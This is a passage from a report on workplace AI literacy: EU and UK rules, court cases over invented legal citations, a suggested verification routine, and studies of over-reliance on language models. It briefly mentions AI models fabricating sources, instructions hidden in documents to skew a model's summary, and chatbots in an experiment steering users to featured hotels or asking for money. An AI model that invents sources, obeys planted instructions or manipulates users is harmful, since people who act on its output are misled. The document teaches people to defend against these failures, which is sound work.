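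In practice the old standard was weaker than it looked. Organisations only had to do their best, and the Commission prescribed no curriculum, test or certificate. It would also have been hard to tell whether an employee had reached a sufficient level. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief, cites a systematic review which found that researchers had designed the validated tests of AI literacy for students and the general public. Few of those tests had gone through more than basic validation. A regulator could hardly have enforced a level that nobody knew how to measure, so the revision probably makes little difference for now. But it removes the phrase on which a regulator could have based a real standard once good tests existed.

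In *EU AI Act* (2026), KI-Campus, a German platform for AI courses, welcomed the fact that the duty had survived at all, though as a course provider it has an obvious interest in that outcome.

### Supervision and records

National market surveillance authorities supervise Article 4, according to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*. The Commission lists more than 40 training initiatives from companies and public bodies, but copying one does not create a presumption of compliance. Penalties depend on each country's law. A person who suffers harm and blames it on an organisation's failure to comply can also bring a private claim, according to the National Law Review's report on the Commission's 2025 guidance.

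The Bundesnetzagentur does not ask for standardised courses, outside certificates or an "AI officer". But it warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if harm results. It therefore advises organisations to record which measures they took, what these covered, how long they lasted and who took part. These records will help an organisation defend itself after an accident, but they do not show whether staff check the model's answers. An organisation that wants to know this must collect other data.

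### The UK and the US

Interface describes the EU as the first jurisdiction with a binding duty of this kind across the whole economy. In the United States, an executive order promotes AI literacy through schools, teacher training and apprenticeships, but does not oblige employers to take part. The risk-management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, never uses the term "AI literacy" and calls only for personnel to receive risk training relevant to their duties.

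The UK government relies mainly on free courses. Working with companies including Google and Microsoft, it aims to train 10 million workers by 2030, and people who complete the courses earn a digital badge. But training is mandatory for government communicators who use Assist, a generative AI tool built for them, according to Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025). Assist has users in more than 200 government organisations.

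### Whether written guidance is enough

English judges have considered what happens when a profession relies on written warnings. The High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) dealt with two cases together. In one, a junior barrister acting for a man who needed emergency housing cited court decisions that did not exist. In the other, an £89.4 million claim against a bank and a related company, the claimant's side put forward 45 citations, 18 of them to nonexistent cases, including one attributed to the judge who was reading the papers.

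The court found "no shortage of professional guidance" about these risks. The solicitors' regulator, the barristers' regulator and the Bar Council had published warnings between October 2023 and January 2024. The judges concluded that guidance "on its own is insufficient", and that heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical and effective measures to ensure lawyers follow it. In future cases, lawyers can expect the court to ask whether their leaders have done so.

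We can't tell from two failures how many other lawyers the warnings kept out of trouble, and a court that disciplines lawyers sees only the failures. But the judges were right that publishing a warning doesn't ensure anybody reads it or acts on it.

The two cases also suggest a limit to AI training. The barrister denied using generative AI and gave no coherent explanation of where the invented cases had come from. The solicitor in the bank case had relied on research his client had done with AI tools, and a lesson about chatbots might have seemed irrelevant to him because he wasn't using one. A rule that somebody must open every cited case before a document goes to court would have exposed the invented cases in both documents, wherever they came from.

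Regulators responded partly with more guidance. Gatehouse Chambers' *AI hallucinations and professional liability* reports that the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, issued another document on 18 May 2026. Judges have concentrated on supervisors. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, a 2026 immigration decision, the Upper Tribunal wrote that lawyers breach their duty if they fail to supervise the work of people they are responsible for. Mondaq's *Upper Tribunal observes that uploading confidential documents into open source AI tools* reports that solicitors are likely to be referred to a regulator if they don't make the staff they supervise aware of the dangers of using non-specialist AI for legal research, or don't carry out appropriate checks.

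The personal consequences can be severe. In its first case about a lawyer's use of AI, the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal (2026) struck a foreign lawyer off the register over nonexistent cases and incorrect legal propositions. The lawyer had denied intending to mislead, and cited ill-health and stress.

Holding supervisors responsible for an error changes who bears the loss. A managing partner who may have to explain the firm's checks to a judge has a reason to pay for them that a leaflet doesn't provide.

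### A training programme, step by step

No law prescribes a curriculum, so organisations have to put one together from advice. The seven steps below draw on the UK toolkit, the German regulator's guide and short guidance from the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man. Most of the steps are sensible but untested.

| Step | Tested or advice only |
|---|---|
| List who uses which tool, and for what | Expert advice only |
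| Sort tasks by the cost of an error and the ease of checking | Expert advice only |
| Teach the typical failures | Tested in short experiments |
| Teach a verification routine | Expert advice, and a professional duty for lawyers in England and Wales |
| Practise on real tasks with planted errors, and give feedback | Partly tested, on puzzles rather than office work |
| Retrain when the tool changes | Expert advice only |
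| Measure behaviour, not attendance | Expert advice only |

An organisation should list what its staff use the model for, because it can't teach them to check their work without knowing this. The team that built Assist surveyed and interviewed its users, and read a random sample of their prompts with the names removed. Many early users were summarising documents and drafting communications plans. The team could then ask whether Assist was any good at those tasks, and whether to improve it.

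Reading prompts can reveal uses of the official tool that employees might forget or prefer not to mention if asked. But the employer's logs won't show that someone pasted a contract into a private chatbot account, so the survey should also ask about other tools and promise not to punish honest answers.

The Assist team then considered how each use could go wrong. It listed more than 100 risks, ranked them by likelihood and severity, and kept 33 to monitor. For a small firm, one page with columns for the person, the tool, the task and the worst plausible error would be enough.

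The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man suggests separating safer uses of language models from higher-risk ones. It counts drafting generic text and summarising non-sensitive public material as safer, if somebody checks the result. Higher-risk uses include decisions, legal and personnel matters, production code, and anything involving sensitive data.

Staff should sort tasks by how easily they can check the output, as well as by the damage an error could do. An error in a statistic or a case citation can be harmful and takes a minute to look up, so staff should check every one. A list of ideas for a workshop is hard to check, but errors in it hardly matter, so staff can use it as it is. Tasks such as summarising a thousand letters are more difficult, because errors can be harmful and checks are slow. An organisation should break such a task into parts that people can check, or not give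 it to the model.

Interface proposes sorting people into three tiers instead. Everybody gets general awareness training. People who need an AI system for their job also learn its limits and how to verify its output, and those who operate or oversee high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, learn to monitor and override them. The tiers are useful for deciding who attends which course. But Interface leaves incidental chatbot users in the lowest tier, even though their errors can be just as harmful as a regular user's. A lawyer who tries a chatbot once, the night before a deadline, needs the verification routine at least as much as a daily user does.

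The Bundesnetzagentur recommends training in three stages. The first covers the basics of data and AI, including some history and an overview of the technology. The second covers the technical aspects, risks and legal classification of the organisation's own systems. The third is specific to each role. The regulator stresses that these recommendations are not binding.

An employer with two hours to spend should keep the first stage short. Knowing the history of AI doesn't help anybody notice a false quotation, and the small writing-assistant experiment mentioned earlier also counts against dwelling on how a tool was built. The failures themselves deserve most of the time, and staff should see an example of each from the tool they use:

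- an invented source, quotation or fact;
- a real source that doesn't support the claim attached to it;
- an answer that leaves out something important;
- an answer that follows the slant of the question;
- an answer that somebody else has manipulated, by hiding instructions to the model in a document it reads.

Government Communications illustrates the fourth with an imaginary researcher, Jordan, who asks a model to "summarise findings that demonstrate the positive impact" of a policy and gets only the favourable evidence. Because every sentence in such a summary may be accurate, the lesson should include rewriting the question, for instance to ask for the findings on both sides.

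The toolkit mainly criticises what it calls the "may contain nuts" approach, in which an organisation publishes a disclaimer and leaves users to work out how to respond. It recommends telling people how to avoid each risk in their own task. On this view, "Check for bias" is a poor instruction because staff may not know what to look for. Training can also tell staff where to report abusive or offensive output.

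**Teach a verification routine.** The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man tells users to treat a model's output as suggestions rather than facts and to open the original document instead of trusting a summary. People also need a procedure that they can follow when they are busy. One that fits the evidence on over-reliance would be:

1. Before reading the output, write down what a complete answer would have to cover.
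2. Mark every name, number, quotation and reference in the output.
3. Find each of them in a source that does not depend on the model.
4. Read enough of the source to see whether it supports the sentence.
5. Compare the output with the list from the first step, and look for gaps.

The first and last steps are included because people who read a polished plan tend to miss what it leaves out. The fourth matters because a real source can still be misquoted or irrelevant. In the bank case, many of the genuine decisions cited in the documents either did not contain the quoted passages or had nothing to do with the dispute.

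For the third step, each profession needs its own list of acceptable sources. The High Court named some sources for English lawyers, including the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' collection of judgments and the databases of reputable legal publishers. A finance team might list the general ledger and signed contracts, and a personnel team might list the current staff handbook.

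The model itself should not be on anybody's list of sources for checking its answers. In *Zzaman*, a tax case, a tribunal suggested several ways to make AI research safer, including telling the model not to answer if it was unsure and asking it for the weaknesses of the case. The High Court later said it did not think these two requests reduced the risk materially, and called checking against an authoritative source "the critical safeguard". It did not object to the tribunal's suggestion that users ask the model for specific paragraph numbers, which make a wrong answer quicker to expose, though no less likely.

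Trainers can take real outputs from the tool that staff use, put errors into some of them, and ask people to decide which ones they would send out. They should tell each person straight afterwards what they missed. Immediate feedback, combined with payment, helped people reject wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, but that result does not show whether the habit would carry over from a puzzle to a contract or last beyond the session.

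Some of the outputs in a training exercise must be correct, and the trainer should count false alarms as well as misses. Suppose eight of 20 outputs are faulty. An employee who rejects all 20 has caught every error but would be useless at work. One who rejects seven faulty outputs and one correct one has come close to appropriate reliance, which means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones.

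An exercise in which 40% of outputs are wrong is also poor preparation for a tool that is wrong 1% of the time, because people watch less closely for rare errors. A manager could plant an occasional error in ordinary work, as long as somebody records each one and removes it before the document leaves the office. Staff should know in advance that this happens. Otherwise the first person caught missing an error will reasonably feel tricked, and colleagues may become less willing to admit mistakes.

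**Training should change when the tool changes.** The Bundesnetzagentur advises refresher training because systems and their uses change over time. With language models, the errors change too. A course from 2023 that taught lawyers to look for nonexistent cases would leave them badly prepared for a newer model whose mistakes are subtler. A yearly refresher may come months after the supplier has replaced the model, so it would be better to update the planted errors whenever the model changes, using mistakes staff have found in its recent output.

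Organisations should measure whether training changes how staff behave. Interface notes that a record of completed courses shows only that the training took place, and recommends assessing whether understanding improved. Such assessments are better, but people can understand a risk and still not act on it. The Assist team tracked some risks with login rates and survey questions about use and attitudes, which also can't show whether users check the output they receive.

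Two measures come closer. One is the share of AI-assisted documents for which the author opened the sources. An employer can ask staff to record this and then check a sample. The other is the share of planted errors that people catch. To detect a rise in that share from 40% to 60%, an employer needs about 100 planted errors before the course and another 100 after it, or somewhat more if the same few people review many of them. That is manageable, whereas detecting a fall in rare, serious errors would take thousands of documents. However, the employer learns only how people behave when they know that someone may be testing them, and can only infer that clients are better off.

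### An example: summarising consultation responses

Suppose a government department has asked the public about a ban on pavement parking. It has received 1,200 written responses, 60 from organisations and the rest from individuals. A policy team wants a language model to sort the responses into themes and draft a summary for the minister.

The Isle of Man's guidance lists summarising public material as one of the safer uses, but it also warns about managers who base a decision on a summary that misses key details or misrepresents its source. Because the minister will be making a decision, the team should treat the task as high-risk and divide up the checks before anybody runs the model. The arrangement below is an illustration based on the guidance and has not been tested.

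| Who | What they check | Against what |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Every quotation and every figure | The original responses, and a spreadsheet of the tick-box answers |
| Colleague who has not seen the summary | Whether a theme is missing, and whether the model sorted responses correctly | A random sample of 100 responses from individuals |
| Policy lead | Every statement about an organisation's position | The full responses of all 60 organisations |
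| Senior official, who signs off | Whether the other checks took place, and five statements picked at random | The team's record of its checks, and the original responses |

The analyst's work is the easiest to check. A text search will show whether a respondent wrote a quoted sentence. Figures such as "62% support the ban" should come from the spreadsheet, since counting tick-boxes doesn't require a language model. This also limits the damage if somebody has hidden an instruction in a response telling the model to describe the opposition as overwhelming.

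The colleague reads the 100 responses without having seen the model's themes, writes a separate list of themes and assigns each response to one or more of them. A point raised by 3% of the individuals has a 96% chance of appearing in the sample, but one raised by only six people has a 42% chance. Those six might be wheelchair users describing a danger that nobody else has noticed, so the team should also search the whole set for words that the people most affected are likely to use.

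Before comparing the colleague's sorting with the model's, the team should decide how much disagreement it will accept, because a tired team with a deadline is likely to accept a poor result. For example, it might decide that if the two differ on more than ten of the 100 responses, people will sort the disputed themes again by hand. Two careful human readers would also disagree about some responses, so a third person should review the differences before the team concludes that the model was wrong.

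If a response from an individual takes three minutes to read and one from an organisation takes ten, the colleague needs five hours and the policy lead needs ten. Checking 40 quotations at a minute each brings the total to about 16 hours, compared with about 67 hours to read all 1,200 responses. The model still saves a lot of time, but a manager who has planned no hours for checking will think it saves much more.

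To prepare, the team could practise on an old consultation whose responses it knows well. In a summary of it, the trainer would plant a made-up quotation, reverse one organisation's position, write "most respondents" where the figure was 45%, and delete a theme. The trainer would look mainly at whether staff notice the missing theme, since the other three errors are visible on the page and staff following the routine would check those passages directly.

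Government Communications says that a person overseeing AI output must have relevant expertise, enough time, and the authority to challenge the output or the way people are using the tool. Training provides only part of the expertise, and neither the time nor the authority. The toolkit's imaginary hiring manager, Sarah, has to review all of an AI tool's candidate scores before she invites people to interview. She reads each score and the reason given for it, finds them all plausible and changes nothing.

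A senior official who reads a well-written summary and signs it would be doing the same, so the official in the example opens five original responses and notes what they contain. The official must also be able to delay publication, and the analyst must be able to report a problem on the last afternoon without being penalised. If the timetable doesn't allow the 16 hours of checks, the official should refuse to sign, and give the minister the tick-box figures and the organisations' own responses instead.

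## Do short lessons and warnings reduce over-reliance?

A page of reading or a one-line warning costs almost nothing compared with trainers, planted errors and hours of checking, so employers will want to know whether it is enough. Researchers have tested lessons lasting from a few seconds to a few hours, mostly on students and people recruited online. Just telling people that AI makes mistakes has had small and unreliable effects on how many mistakes they accept. Lessons that include practice have worked somewhat better, but mainly for what people practised.

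### Reading about a model's limits

The first results were encouraging. In 2021, Chiang and Yin found that people over-relied less on a machine learning model after reading a short warning that it does worse on unfamiliar data. In 2023, Morrill and Noetel reported that a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance (rejecting the AI's advice when it is right). Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, describe both results and point out that the earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from a language model.

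The content of the warning matters too. Chiang and Yin's participants learned when to distrust the model, but nobody can give ChatGPT users such a simple rule, because an invented court case looks much like a real one. A language model also gives fluent reasons for its answers, whereas a prediction model may give only a number or a label.

Puppart and Aru tested a short lesson about ChatGPT with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Nineteen of them read a text on how ChatGPT works, what it gets wrong and how to use it, with screenshots of real errors, which took 4.3 minutes on average. The other 17 read only a general introduction, which took 0.9 minutes. All the students then did eight maths puzzles written for pupils four or five years younger, each shown with a screenshot of an answer from GPT-4o. Half of the answers were wrong. Students decided whether to use each answer,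 and if they rejected it, they chose from four others.

| | Read the lesson | Read only the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right answers rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The students could have spotted the mistakes. In one answer, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students still accepted its conclusion.

The seven-point difference in wrong answers accepted is not statistically significant, but the study was far too small to show that the lesson doesn't work. Given how much the students' scores varied, the true effect could be anything from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 13. The researchers would have needed about 250 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of seven points. The paper's title therefore states the conclusion more firmly than the evidence supports.

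The increase in rejected correct answers is statistically significant (p = 0.025), but its size is also very uncertain. The wording of the question, "Do you use ChatGPT's recommendation?", may explain part of the increase. A student who had just read about ChatGPT's errors might have answered no just to try the puzzle alone. Because the researchers had removed ChatGPT's answer from the list of alternatives, that student could no longer choose the correct answer and was counted as having rejected good advice.

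The simplest explanation still seems to be that the lesson made students more suspicious of ChatGPT in general. Puppart and Aru doubt this because students would then have accepted fewer wrong answers as well, but those who had read the lesson did accept fewer, by seven percentage points. They made the right decision about ChatGPT's answer 57% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the others. General suspicion would lead to even worse decisions with a model that is usually right. If the model were wrong on 5% of questions, the same changes in behaviour would lead students to reject about four more wrong answers and about 170 more right ones in every thousand questions.

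The students who read the lesson felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not about its limitations, although much of the text covered them. Puppart and Aru suggest that the students may already have known about these limitations. The students who read the lesson also spent no longer on their decisions. Across both groups, students who took longer accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones, so telling people to slow down may not be enough either.

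The researchers left out five students who spent less than 30 seconds on the lesson. This makes sense when testing what a text can teach, but workplace training also has to include the staff who click through without reading.

Reading about AI can also make people rely on it more. In an experiment by Pinski and colleagues, described in *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, people who had read a text about AI delegated 14.1 percentage points more of their decisions to it. The AI improved participants' results on average, so delegating more was mostly sensible, but the same lesson could hurt their results with a worse tool.

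### One-line warnings

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested an even shorter intervention. Participants played doctors and classified pictures of tissue as healthy or diseased by whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI system, not a language model, labelled each of 60 pictures. It mislabelled ten, all with the same 40/60 mix of cells, and anyone who looked carefully could see the mistake.

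The first experiment had 175 students. On the ten mislabelled pictures, those who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made errors 13% of the time, compared with 20% for those who read that 80% were correct and 29% for those who read neither. Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to stress the risk of error than the accuracy. The averages are consistent with this, but the difference between the two messages was not significant. The only clear difference was between the students who read "20% wrong" and those who read nothing about accuracy, and it appeared only in the second half of the task. Earlier experiments by Kim and Song, which the paper cites, also found no difference between the two wordings. An employer has nothing to lose by stating the error rate instead of the success rate, but is unlikely to gain much.

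The second experiment used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. Among 198 people recruited online, those who read the warning made errors on about 17% of the mislabelled pictures, compared with about 30% for those who didn't. The third experiment repeated the test and added a group who worked without AI. The error rates were 32% with the warning and 35% without it, not a significant difference. The group without AI got 4% of the same pictures wrong.

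The difference between these two seemingly contradictory results could be due to chance. Combining them gives a reduction of roughly nine percentage points, though the true effect could be close to zero. Even nine points would be modest compared with the 28-point gap in the third experiment between people with a warning and people without AI.

The warning may have had so little effect because participants already knew that the AI made mistakes. In the third experiment, more than 80% of both AI-assisted groups said they had noticed errors in its recommendations. On average, they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. They still followed it on about a third of the pictures it got wrong.

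At least the warnings did not make people reject good advice. Error rates on the correctly labelled pictures barely differed between the groups.

More strongly worded warnings may not help. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau asked people to classify geometric shapes with advice from an AI system that got worse during the experiment. Urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary by TRR 318, the research group behind the study.

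### Lessons with practice

A longer lesson at a French middle school produced clearer changes. In the workshop described in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, pupils aged 13 to 15 spent two hours learning how language models work and fail. They discussed faulty answers together, then worked in small groups on prompts (the requests people type into a model). They predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

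Two days later the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and three of the six prompts left out information the model needed. The 76 pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of these incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% among the 40 pupils who had not. After accepting one, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other pupils. They accepted complete prompts almost as often as the others did (74.4% against 79.2%), so they had not become suspicious of every prompt. However, the groups did not differ significantly on a combined measure of how well pupils distinguished complete prompts from incomplete ones.

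Their final answers were only slightly better, averaging 11.38 points out of 20 against 10.29 for the other pupils (p = 0.040). There are several reasons to doubt that the workshop caused this difference. Timetables decided which classes attended, and the researchers did not measure pupils' science ability beforehand. Taught pupils also had to attend on two days near the end of the school year, and 27 missed the second. The comparison group had to attend only once, so the taught group may have contained more of the motivated pupils. The statistical test also treats pupils as independent of one another, although whole classes were assigned to one group or the other, which makes the result look stronger than it is. The difference in follow-up questions is much larger and harder to attribute to these problems.

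Accepting an incomplete prompt is not quite over-reliance. The pupils had to notice that something was missing from the question, and asking the model again was a good way to fix that. Asking again works poorly when the answer is false, as the earlier example of the chatbot and the salt tablets showed. The workshop did not teach pupils to check facts against outside sources, and the researchers did not measure whether pupils checked them.

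*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMimic, a 15-minute game in which people play the part of a language model in training. Players pick the next word in a sentence, imitate sample answers, and choose between two replies to earn a higher reward. After each choice they see their score change and read a short explanation, for instance of what a hallucination is. Some examples deal with manipulation. In the experiment, 141 US adults played the game and 133 watched a video on the history of AI.

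The players rated their own AI literacy higher afterwards, at 55.2 out of 70 compared with 51.4. Each participant then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money for no particular cause, and the third helped them book a hotel while promoting certain "featured" ones. The players' odds of going along with the chatbot were 42% lower, but this means a smaller drop in the share of people who agreed. In the control group, 32.4% agreed to pay the chatbot that named no cause, and odds 42% lower would reduce that to about 22%. The result is only just significant (p = 0.045), and participants knew that no real money was involved.

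The rise in self-rated literacy did not explain the resistance. People who rated their literacy higher were no harder to persuade than people who rated it lower. This is another reason not to judge a course by how much staff say they have learned.

People can also resist a chatbot without judging it well. Players were less likely to go along with each of the three chatbots, including the one collecting for charity. Neither donating to Save the Children nor declining is a wrong answer, so the experiment can't show that players' decisions improved. Players also rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful than the control group did, which Fan and colleagues find encouraging. But that chatbot was steering players towards particular hotels, so the higher ratings could equally reflect misplaced trust.

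LLMimic complicates the earlier advice not to dwell on how a model is built, which was based partly on the small writing-assistant experiment. LLMimic's players learned how a model is built and became harder to persuade. The results may differ because of the examples of manipulation, the practice, or the outcomes measured, since one study counted errors and the other counted payments and bookings. We can't separate these explanations using the two studies.

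### Letting trainees experience failures

Long before ChatGPT, researchers on industrial automation tried the more direct method of letting trainees see the system fail. For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey paid 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and an experimenter told them how well they had spotted the faults.

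All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. The first time it missed a fault, 80% of those who had only been warned missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. The groups were tiny (18% is two people), but the difference was statistically significant. The second time the aid missed a fault, the two groups overlooked it at similar rates (22% and 18%). The warned group had learned from one failure on the job what the other group had learned in training, but on a real spacecraft that first failure could be harmful.

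The aid misdiagnosed the last fault. 74% of the students followed its diagnosis, and experiencing missed alarms in training made no difference. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at every reading needed to prove it false.

An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, which the same paper summarises, found the reverse pattern. Trainees who had seen false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only heard that failures were possible, but they were no more watchful when the aid reported no fault. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every main function. By the same logic, employees who have practised only spotting invented citations might still overlook a missing step in a plan.

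*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this older research, concludes more pessimistically that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The spacecraft experiments are compatible with that if "prevented" means eliminated, because experience of failures made one kind of error much rarer but did not eliminate it.

A proper test of the idea with language models would let trainees accept a planted error, show them what they had missed, and test them on different work days later. None of the language-model experiments described so far does all three. Shaw and Nave's experiment with payment and feedback comes closest, but its participants were not given a different task or a later test.

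### Why do the results differ?

The table sets out the main differences between the lessons.

| Lesson | Length | Practice and feedback | How often the AI was wrong in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about ChatGPT | 4 minutes | None | Half the answers | No clear change in wrong answers accepted; more right answers rejected |
| Warnings on tissue pictures | One or two sentences | None about the AI's errors | One picture in six | Fewer errors in two experiments, no clear change in a third |
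| French workshop | 2 hours | Practice on prompts, with group discussion | Half the suggested prompts were incomplete | Fewer incomplete prompts accepted; slightly better final answers |
| LLMimic | 15 minutes | Multiple-choice questions with immediate feedback | Not applicable | Fewer people persuaded |
| Spacecraft simulator | An hour with the aid, after earlier manual training | Two missed alarms, with feedback | Three faults in 14 | Fewer missed alarms overlooked at first; no change in wrong diagnoses accepted |

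Chance probably explains some of the disagreement between studies. Vicente and Matute gave the same general warning with the same error rate in two experiments, but only one showed a clear effect while people had the AI's help. If texts and warnings typically reduce acceptance of wrong advice by five or ten percentage points, small studies will often miss the effect and sometimes exaggerate it. The Estonian result would also fit this explanation.

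The error rate is a less convincing explanation, at least for accepted errors, because the results for warnings varied while the error rate stayed the same. It matters more for judging whether a lesson is worthwhile, because when half the answers in an experiment are wrong, a lesson has many chances to prevent an error and comparatively few to make people reject a good answer.

The lesson might have made Estonian students reject good advice, while the warnings on the tissue pictures did not, because the students' answers were harder to check. Anyone who doubted the advice about a picture could look again and see which colour was in the majority, but a student who doubted the advice about a logic puzzle had to solve it, and one who couldn't had only a general suspicion to go on. If this is right, a warning will do least harm where staff can check the answer quickly, for example in a database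 of court cases. Nobody has tested this by giving the same lesson for tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are hard to check.

Of these differences, practice is the most promising. All three lessons that included it changed what people did, though LLMimic's result is borderline and the French classes were not assigned at random. The gains were also narrow. Pupils who practised revising prompts got better at handling prompts, and trainees who saw missed alarms got better at catching them. None of these lessons had people practise opening an independent source to check a language model's answer, and none of the tests measured whether they would.

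The longer lessons were also the ones that included practice, so the effects of length and practice are hard to separate. Almost nothing is known about how long the benefit lasts. The French pupils took their test two days after the lesson, while the Estonian students, LLMimic's players and the participants who read warnings took theirs immediately afterwards.

The studies also measured different things. *Reliance Drills*, a proposal for how organisations could test their staff, defines over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person "would solve more effectively on their own". Measuring this requires knowing how people do without the AI. Of the experiments in the table, only Vicente and Matute's third compared AI users with people working unaided from the start. Its AI users did slightly better with a warning than without one, but would have done far better by ignoring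 the AI.

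## Does training at work prevent costly errors?

Most of the lessons above were given to school pupils or people recruited online, who lost little by accepting a wrong answer. Training might help employees more, because they know more about their work and have more to lose, or it might help them less, because busy employees may click through a course just to finish it. Finding out requires an experiment in which randomly chosen employees get the training and the rest do not.

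### Half an hour of training for consultants

The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) worked with researchers from several universities to run such an experiment on 758 of its junior consultants in 2023. Candelon, Krayer and colleagues (2023) describe it in *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI*. The experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken, so the scores are out of date, but the comparison between trained and untrained staff is still useful.

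About half of the consultants had to recommend which of a fictitious company's three brands it should invest in, using interviews with its executives and a spreadsheet of its results. The researchers had made the problem hard enough that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong, but a careful person could solve it. One group worked without GPT-4, a second could use it, and a third could use it after about 30 minutes of training.

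The trained consultants did worst, even though the trainers had shown them how GPT-4 can fail at reasoning and cautioned them against relying on it heavily for problems like this one. The trainers had also explained good practice, gone through an example, and let the consultants try GPT-4 on a task they had just finished without it.

| Group | Right recommendation (approximate) |
|---|---|
| No GPT-4 | 85% |
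| GPT-4, no training | 72% |
| GPT-4 after training | 61% |

Candelon and colleagues report the 85% figure. The other two figures follow from the drops of 13 and 24 percentage points that MIT Sloan reports. BCG's headline figure, that consultants with GPT-4 did 23% worse, appears to be a relative drop for the two GPT-4 groups combined.

Each group had roughly 125 people. If training made no difference, groups that small would still differ by chance by 11 points or more about one time in 16. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that training does harm, but fairly good evidence that this training didn't help much.

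Candelon and colleagues wonder whether the training made people overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. Another possibility is that the consultants practised working with GPT-4 but not catching its mistakes. People in the earlier experiments improved mainly at what they had practised. If GPT-4 did well on the familiar task, the consultants may have trusted it more afterwards, despite the warning.

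Lack of motivation is a less likely explanation, because the results counted towards the consultants' annual bonuses and managers learned who finished in the top fifth. Many participants said afterwards that they found GPT-4's reasons very convincing. Dell'Acqua, who also ran the experiment with recruiters, told MIT Sloan that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends".

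The experiment measured people's decisions about a fictional company, so no client lost money. In real consulting work, a manager would normally see a junior colleague's recommendation before the client did, and might catch the error. The effect of the training on harm could therefore be smaller than its effect on people's answers.

### Physicians with 20 hours of training

Half an hour of training may be too short. In Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues studied physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using language models and judging their output. The study did not test the effect of that training, though its results are easy to misread that way.

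*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial that enrolled 60 physicians, 58 of whom finished. They had 75 minutes for up to six written cases. For each case, they named the likely diagnoses, the findings for and against them, and the next steps, and experts graded the answers. All the physicians could use their usual sources, and half could also consult GPT-4o.

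Physicians with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those without it. After statistical adjustment, the gain was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about the same time per case.

That is a large benefit from having GPT-4o, at least on written cases. But the physicians without it had also taken the course. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), required every participant to have completed at least ten hours of training. The results therefore don't show whether untrained physicians would have gained 10, 27 or 35 points from GPT-4o.

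The trial does suggest that training had not taught the physicians to rely on the model appropriately. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so they must have passed over some good advice. But physicians did better than GPT-4o in 31% of cases, according to LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi teaches. Qazi attributes this to red flags and details of context that the model seems to have missed. Copying every answer would have raised the average score but worsened the results in those cases.

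A US trial published in 2024 tested 50 physicians who had received no such course. They scored 76% with a language model and 74% without one, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Training may not explain why they gained only two points while the Pakistani physicians gained 27, because the US physicians scored about 31 points higher without any help and so had much less room to improve.

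A fairer comparison is the share of the available help that physicians used. In the US trial, the model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians without it, and physicians who had it gained two points. In Pakistan, GPT-4o alone scored about 39 points higher than physicians without it, and physicians who had it gained 27.5 points. The trained physicians in Pakistan therefore used about 70% of the available help, and the US physicians used about an eighth.

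This fits the idea that training helps people use good advice. But physicians who find a case difficult also have more reason to accept advice, and the two trials used different models in different countries. If the training did make physicians more willing to follow GPT-4o, that would help only when GPT-4o was right.

Qazi and colleagues then tested what happens when ChatGPT is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, they gave 44 physicians six written cases and the option of reading ChatGPT's recommendations. Half could read the original recommendations, and the other half could read a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. About 70% of each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

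| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

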